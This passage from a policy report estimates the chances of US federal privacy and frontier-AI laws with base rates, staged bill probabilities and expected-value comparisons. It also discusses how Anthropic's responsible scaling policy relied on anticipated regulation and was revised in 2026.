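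The yearly figures of 1/10 and 1/11 are hazard rates, meaning the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Under Laplace's rule, the hazard rate falls over time because each year without a law is further evidence that such laws are rare. If the forecaster already knew the true rate, a year without a law would not change the estimate. The hazard rate would then stay constant, as it did in the model of political pressure, where the chance of a change stayed at one in four for every two years. A constant hazard rate of 10 percent a year gives a 19 percent chance of a law within two years and a 57 percent chance within eight.

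Laplace's rule assumes that a law has the same chance of passing every year and that one year's result doesn't affect the next. It also assumes that, before seeing any evidence, the forecaster considered every possible value of that chance equally likely. This last assumption is odd for legislation, since it implies a 50 percent chance of a law in the first year.

The estimate also depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show that two people with the same record can get different results if one counts in years and the other in decades. For a record with no successes, they recommend dividing the time ahead by the sum of the time ahead and the time observed, which gives the same result in any unit.

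| How the forecaster counts | Empty record | Chance of a law by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| In two-year Congresses, from 2019 | 4 Congresses | 17% |
| In years, from 2019 | 8 years | 18% |
| In months, from 2019 | 96 months | 20% |
| With Sevilla and Erdil's formula, from 2019 | 8 years | 20% |
| In years, from 2000 | 27 years | 7% |

Here the estimate depends on the starting date but hardly on the unit. Many people began to expect a law in 2019, which is a reason to start there, but the Federal Trade Commission had asked Congress for online privacy legislation in 2000, so the longer record is at least as reasonable.

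A different starting belief can change the answer even more. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rival to Laplace's rule that allows for the possibility that a pattern has no exceptions. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) compares the two. Suppose a forecaster in 2019 gave a 50 percent chance that Congress would never pass a law and a 50 percent chance that Laplace's assumptions held. Eight years without the law are certain if Congress will never pass it, but have only a one in nine chance under Laplace's assumptions. After those eight years, the forecaster's belief in "never" therefore rises to 90 percent, and the chance of a law by the end of 2028 is about 2 percent, compared with 18 percent under Laplace's assumptions alone.

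Congress passed a stablecoin law after several failures, so a privacy law could still pass. A range of 7 to 20 percent seems fair for its chance before considering the new Congress.

The same rule gives a 2/(4 + 2 + 1), or 29 percent, chance of a federal law on frontier AI by the end of 2028. The count starts in 2023, when Schumer promised such a law within months. The figure is higher than for privacy only because the record is shorter. Sevilla and Erdil warn that such rules perform worst when there are few observations and good reasons to expect a long wait, as is the case here.

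### Split the event into stages

A rate based on years in which no rule arrived does not reflect what is known about a particular bill, such as whether it has passed one chamber. Separately estimating the bill's chance of passing each remaining stage uses that information.

The forecasting site 535.fyi does this by computer for bills in Congress. 535.fyi's *Track record* (2026) gives the formula for a bill that has not yet had a vote:

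chance of becoming law = chance of reaching a floor vote × chance of passing if there is a vote × chance of surviving the other chamber and the president

The AI-WISE Act shows how much the scheduling stage can matter. The bill would have the Small Business Administration give small firms educational material about AI tools. It would not impose binding rules on developers, and hardly anyone opposes it. A House committee approved it 27 to 0, and the House passed it by voice vote on 20 January 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *AI–WISE Act*. In June, 535.fyi's *H.R. 5784 — AI–WISE Act* (2026) gave it a 69 percent chance of getting at least 60 votes in the Senate if senators voted on it, but only a 12 percent chance of becoming law.

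Dividing 12 by 69 gives roughly a 17 percent chance that everything else that has to happen does happen. Most of the doubt is probably about whether the Senate would take up the bill, because no vote was scheduled and presidents rarely veto bills like this. A headline that a bill "has the votes" therefore covers only the easier part of the forecast.

The same gap appears in the House. In April a House committee voted 37 to 7 for the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act. 535.fyi gave it a 99 percent chance of passing the House if members voted on it, but only a 7 percent chance of getting a vote. With a 17 percent chance of then getting past the Senate and the president, the bill had about a 1 percent chance of becoming law. 535.fyi gave a bill on AI in financial services a 62 percent chance of a House vote, but only a 5 percent chance of becoming law.

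The site's own tests suggest that scheduling is also harder to predict than voting. It tested its models on five past Congresses, training them each time only on earlier ones. Its forecasts of members' votes had 66 to 76 percent less squared error than forecasts based only on average rates, while its forecasts of which bills would become law had 9 to 13 percent less. None of its live forecasts had resolved when the site launched in June, so its probabilities are more useful for identifying the weakest stage than as precise odds.

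Forecasters without such a model can still ask who decides whether the next vote happens and what that person has said about it. In 2022, doing so would have led them to focus on Pelosi rather than on the 53 to 2 committee vote.

### Multiply through to what the plan needs

A plan usually depends on more than a law's enactment. Suppose a group is designing safety audits for frontier models because it expects a federal law to make developers need them by the end of 2028. The law must pass, its duties must apply by then, it must still contain the audit requirement, and an authority must enforce it.

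The figures below are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic. Each is the chance that a stage succeeds if the earlier stages have succeeded, so 0.6 is the chance that the duties apply in time if Congress enacts the law.

| | Enacted | Applies in time | Keeps the audit clause | Enforced | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8% |
| Each figure 0.1 higher | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 17% |
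| Each figure 0.1 lower | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.5% |
| Law certain to pass | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 24% |

None of the starting assumptions is especially pessimistic. The assumed chance of enactment is higher than the 29 percent given by Laplace's rule. Most of the successful digital laws gave companies at least a year before their main duties began, so a law passed in 2028 would probably miss the deadline. California dropped the audit requirement when it rewrote its frontier AI bill, so an even chance that a law would keep one seems reasonable.

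The last row is the most useful for planning. Even if Congress were certain to pass the law, the group would have only about a one in four chance of getting what it needs. The bill's text and dates deserve as much attention as its chance of passing, which will get most of the news coverage.

A plan may also have more than one way to succeed. If the group could rely on a state law instead, and the chance of a suitable one were 15 percent, the chance of getting at least one of the two laws would be 1 − (0.92 × 0.85), or about 22 percent. This assumes the two are independent, but a federal law without an audit clause could override a state law that had one, leaving the group without a suitable law.

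### Allow for a shock

A disaster can change the odds of a law within weeks, as WorldCom's admission did for the accounting bill of 2002. A forecaster can account for this by making two estimates, one with a shock and one without, and weighting them by how likely the shock is.

The forecaster should define the shock first, or any alarming event will seem to count. One option is the Obernolte–Trahan draft's threshold of more than 50 people killed or injured or $1 billion in damage. The shock also has to come early enough for Congress to act before the deadline. Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill, so a disaster in the autumn of 2028 would do little to help a plan with a deadline that December.

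These figures are assumptions too:

| | Serious AI incident in time | No such incident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this case | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Law enacted | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Applies in time | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Keeps the audit clause | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Enforced | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| All four | 26% | 3% |

The weighted chance of enactment is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.35, the same as before. But the weighted chance of all four stages is about 10 percent, compared with 8 percent from multiplying the four averages. Multiplying the averages gives a lower figure because it ignores the correlation between stages. For example, an incident that persuades Congress to act would probably also discourage it from weakening the bill.

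The two columns are more informative than the 10 percent figure because they show that the plan will almost certainly fail in a quiet period but has a real chance after a disaster.

Forecasters can easily overestimate how much an incident raises the chance of a law. The Hugging Face breach has not led to a federal law, although it did far less damage than the threshold requires. If a serious incident raised the chance of enactment only to 40 percent, the overall estimate would fall to about 7 percent.

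### Where the estimate can go wrong

Multiplying probabilities also multiplies their errors. In the audit example, raising every input by 0.1 gave a result almost five times as high as lowering every input by 0.1. Flyvbjerg describes the same effect in transport planning, where forecasters combine estimates of cost and demand to judge whether a project is worth building. Rail projects cost 45 percent more than forecast on average and attracted about half the expected passengers, so the combined estimates were often wrong by several times. The audit group should therefore treat 8 percent as "unlikely, perhaps between one in 30 and one in six".

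Adding stages can also make almost any rule look unlikely. Someone who splits a bill's progress into ten steps and gives each an 80 percent chance will get an overall chance of 11 percent, even if success at one step makes the next nearly certain. It is better to use a few stages that each involve a real decision.

Laplace's rule assumes a constant rate, which fits badly with policy that stays the same for a while and then changes suddenly. It treats 2027 as another draw from the same process as 2019, even though the 2026 elections changed who controls both chambers. Democratic leaders will now decide which bills get a vote, and a stage-by-stage estimate can account for that.

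An estimate based only on past failures will miss the laws that do pass. In January 2019, counting the years from 2000 onward without a privacy law would have put the chance of one passing that year at about 5 percent, a far better forecast than Metaverse Law's 60 percent. But a method that gives every technology bill a low chance would have been wrong about the stablecoin law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which both passed in 2025. Putting narrow bills with industry support in a separate class would have given both a higher chance.

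The hardest problem is politics that has no precedent in the reference class. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all past cases, and Cantarelli and colleagues write in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about when the method is valid. AI politics in late 2026 does look unusual. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the main federal privacy bills would have let the government block a product's release. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

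A forecaster can adjust for such signs by converting the base rate to odds. A 29 percent chance is odds of 2 to 5. If a sign is twice as common before a law passes as before another failure, the odds double to 4 to 5, or a 44 percent chance. Hashim's forecast implies at least an even chance, which would take evidence 2.5 times as common before success as before failure.

Few signs are that strong. Privacy legislation failed despite ambitious drafts, lopsided committee votes and letters from chief executives, so signs like these should move the odds only slightly. A scheduled floor vote, or a large AI company backing a specific text it partly dislikes, would deserve more weight. Signs with a common cause should count only once. The September draft and the October framework may both be responses to the summer's incidents, and doubling the odds for each would raise the estimate from 29 to 62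 percent on largely the same evidence.

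## How should plans allow for rules that may not arrive?

Several AI companies adopted safety policies that partly relied on laws nobody had passed. Anthropic's is the best documented because it has published its early hopes for regulation and its explanation of why it changed course.

### A safety policy that counted on governments

Under a responsible scaling policy, a developer decides in advance which abilities would make an AI model too dangerous for its existing safeguards. If a model gets close to those abilities, the developer must improve the safeguards or stop. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, presents such voluntary policies as a testbed for later regulation.

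Anthropic (2023) published the first of these policies that September. It committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the next level of danger. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It said it would loosen the rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state rushing towards an AI catastrophe.

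A pause by one company does little if its competitors carry on, so the policy's supporters hoped governments would extend it to everyone. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Amodei called such policies "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". Evan Hubinger, who helped draft Anthropic's policy, proposed in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that companies would commit to stopping at set danger levels and governments would then turn those commitments into hard regulation. Hubinger offered this as one way things could go well, not as a forecast.

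In late 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. When that period ended in spring 2026, California and New York had enacted transparency laws for frontier developers, but Congress had not.

By then Anthropic had already rewritten its policy, dropping the general commitment to pause on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protecting models from theft by governments, for example, is now mostly a recommendation. Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if all its close competitors could show that their own models were safe. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on risk.

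Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger level. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the company could not meet some of the strictest requirements without help from national security agencies. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

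In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and had worked with METR on the original idea, recalls supporting some goals that looked unachievable for one company. He expected people to "figure something out" if AI advanced quickly and no regulation came. The 2024 version did let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger level without equivalent ones, but even this fallback called for the company to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

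Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people had relied on the promise and that future commitments will be harder to trust. Both think that admitting the change was better than pretending. Sam Bowman of Anthropic conceded, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

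In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say their view of the policy was negative at first and became more positive, partly because the new risk reports also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding similar reports.

The bet on regulation partly succeeded. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the EU now require some version of them. But lawmakers mostly adopted the duties to publish and report, which place little burden on companies. Karnofsky thinks governments find it much easier to require what developers already do. That suggests a voluntary practice can make a law easier to pass, provided that companies can keep up the practice while they wait.

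### When to bet on the rule

Suppose a group that designs safety audits could build the audit that a draft federal bill would require, which hardly anyone would buy without the law. Or it could build a more general audit that companies and state regulators might use anyway. The specialised audit is worth 10 if the rule arrives and 0 if it does not. The general audit is worth 6 if the rule arrives and 4 if it does not.

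If the rule has probability p of arriving, the specialised audit has an expected value of 10p and the general one 4 + 2p. The two are equal when p is one half.

| Chance that the rule arrives | Specialised audit | General audit |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.8 | 4.16 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 60% | 6 | 5.2 |

If the rule has an 8 percent chance of arriving, as estimated in the earlier audit example, the general audit is about five times as valuable as the specialised one. At 60 percent the specialised audit is better, but only by 0.8, so a group that isn't sure whether the chance is 40 or 60 percent loses little by choosing either. An error matters even less at the low end, because the general audit is better at any chance from one in 30 to one in six.

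The calculation changes if building the specialised audit makes the law more likely, perhaps by showing legislators that such audits work. If the law has an 8 percent chance, the project would have to raise that to about 42 percent to match the general audit, and a small group is very unlikely to have that much influence. If the chance is 45 percent, the project would need to raise it to only 49 percent. A group's influence on the law therefore matters most when the chance is already close to the level required. A general audit might also make the law more likely, so only the difference in influence between the two plans should count.

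The group may not have to choose yet. If it builds the general audit and can switch to the specialised one once the law passes, it gets 10 with the law and 4 without. The expected value is then 4.48 if the law has an 8 percent chance of passing and 7.6 if it has a 60 percent chance. The ability to switch is therefore worth up to 0.32 at 8 percent and 1.6 at 60 percent. Switching is often realistic, because a new law's main duties rarely begin at once.

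### What can stand in for a late law

State law is the closest substitute for a federal statute, because it binds companies and carries fines. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. That covers much of what a federal transparency law would do. But SB 53 does not stop a company from adopting a weaker framework, and Congress could override it. States also lack the federal government's expertise in bioterrorism and cyberattacks, a reason Anthropic gave in 2024 for preferring a federal law.

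Liability law lets injured people sue without waiting for a new statute. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. The company agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame. The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts usually act after the harm is done. A lawsuit is also a poor remedy for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

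Insurers could require safety checks before they cover a developer, much as they require sprinklers in a warehouse. But they can also refuse to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Planners who count on insurers to enforce safety should first check that insurers are selling the coverage.

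Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A different administration could use the same method to require safety tests without a new law. But these conditions affect only companies that want the contracts, and each administration sets them according to its own priorities.

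Agencies can act under the powers they already have, as the Commerce Department did when it forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. The Federal Trade Commission used a milder power in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. Such powers are good for getting information and stopping particular products, but they are a poor basis for a lasting duty on the whole industry. In December 2025, for example, the commission cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews.

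Outside testers can produce the evidence that a law might have demanded, if the company gives them access. Under Anthropic's new policy, outside reviewers receive a nearly complete risk report and have 30 days to publish their comments, including any disagreement. The policy requires this review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a researcher would need. Reviewers cannot stop a release. Karnofsky says independent reviewers may also be hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits best able to do the work.

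Voluntary commitments are the quickest to adopt and can be more detailed than a statute. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky doubts that the company would have managed this without its policy. But a commitment does not bind competitors, and the company can withdraw it just when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic had revised the February policy four more times by July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect, so planners need to check the current text.

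The audit group should combine substitutes that would fail for different reasons. Federal preemption could remove a state audit requirement but would not affect contracts with insurers. Competition between developers might end voluntary audits but would not remove a state requirement.

### Preparing for a window

Policy windows close quickly, so anyone who wants a good AI law passed after a disaster should draft it beforehand. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and several of its surveillance powers came from proposals the Justice Department had made years earlier.

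Karnofsky wants Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations to be something governments could enforce if there were "a surge in political will". He describes a system like drug approval, in which developers have to make the case that their models are safe. Anthropic has also promised a "regulatory ladder" of policies that become stricter as risk grows. These are useful starting points, but a bill also has to name the companies it covers, the agency in charge, the penalties and the date its rules start to apply. It should settle what happens to state laws, since that dispute has stopped many other bills. A short version is also useful because supporters may have to attach it to a spending bill.

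The draft bill needs more than one sponsor, ideally from both parties and on the committee that would handle it. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who helped write the 2022 and 2024 privacy bills, left Congress in January 2025, and her party wrote the next privacy bill alone. Supporters should therefore check their list of sponsors after every election, especially when control of the committees changes.

Training staff is the slowest part of preparing. Congressional offices need people who can explain what a clause would do, and an agency needs people who can test models once the law applies. A METR staff member, commenting under Karnofsky's post, said one way METR could be useful was by helping to inform the response if political willingness becomes much higher. The EU's experience shows what can happen when this preparation is neglected. A year after their deadline, most member states had not confirmed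 who would enforce the AI Act.

Supporters also need fallback versions, because bargaining will probably weaken whatever they propose. The audit group's full version might require an outside audit before each release and let a regulator block unsafe models. A weaker version could require one outside audit a year, with a published summary. The weakest would only require developers to disclose whether an outsider had audited each model, which would create some demand for audits and give legislators a record to build on later. If the group ranks these versions in advance, it is less likely to accept a bad compromise or reject a useful one on the last night of a session.

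### Can a low forecast defeat a law?

Campaigners have a good reason to dislike these probability estimates. If they tell donors that a law has an 8 percent chance of passing, some will stop giving, legislators will hear from fewer people, and the law will become even less likely to pass. A commenter under Karnofsky's post made a similar objection, arguing that AI companies are partly responsible for political will and could build it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable.

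Events in 2026 support part of the objection. In the same discussion, Hubinger wrote that it was now "extremely unlikely" that company policies would turn into regulation. Congress still hasn't passed a frontier AI law, so Hubinger has been right so far about federal law. But before the end of the year, Hubinger's chief executive was asking Congress for mandatory limits, and Democrats had won both chambers. Anyone who had expected February's political climate to last would have been poorly prepared by November.

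In the audit example, raising the chance of the law by ten percentage points is worth 1 to a group that relies entirely on it, but only 0.2 to a group that has built the general audit. Groups that prepare for the law to fail therefore gain less if it passes, and may campaign less for it. A group that can switch plans would gain 0.6, which is another reason to keep that option.

A plan can push for a rule without depending on it. In 2024 Anthropic recommended working on several routes at once, with a federal law as the first choice and state law as a backstop. Its 2026 policy promises to campaign for industry-wide rules that the company will not follow alone. But a company can easily neglect such a promise. Williams and Freund think that if one company cannot solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it is. They also argue that an actual pause would have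 been a credible warning that could have moved governments. Karnofsky expects that a pause in early 2026 would have made the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" and encouraged its competitors.

Nobody has tested which is right. A smaller organisation can avoid the dispute by giving its campaign a separate budget, based on what the law would be worth to the public as well as to its own project. It can also publish two forecasts, one for the current level of effort and one for a larger campaign, so that donors can see what their money might change without anyone exaggerating the odds.

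### When a rule arrives in a hurry

Planners who get used to rules not arriving may also be unprepared when one does. Anthropic warned in 2024 that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that slowed progress without preventing disasters. Hurried laws can be expensive. The accounting law that Congress passed after WorldCom's collapse in 2002 made companies report on their internal financial controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that this would cost each company about $91,000 a year, but a later survey of 217 mostly large companies put the average first-year cost at $4.36 million.

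The June 2026 export order, which led Anthropic to shut off two models for every customer, showed that AI companies might get little notice. A developer can prepare by keeping good enough records to block only the users an order covers, and by practising how to withdraw a model without cutting off hospitals or other customers that rely on it.

The audit group's specialised audit could be worth little even if the law passes, because a bill rewritten in a week might require a different kind of audit from the one in the old draft. The group should watch the text as closely as the vote count, and decide beforehand which clauses it would oppose in a bill it otherwise supports. A fixed review date would give lawmakers a chance to correct mistakes, but also give opponents an opening, as the delay in Colorado did.
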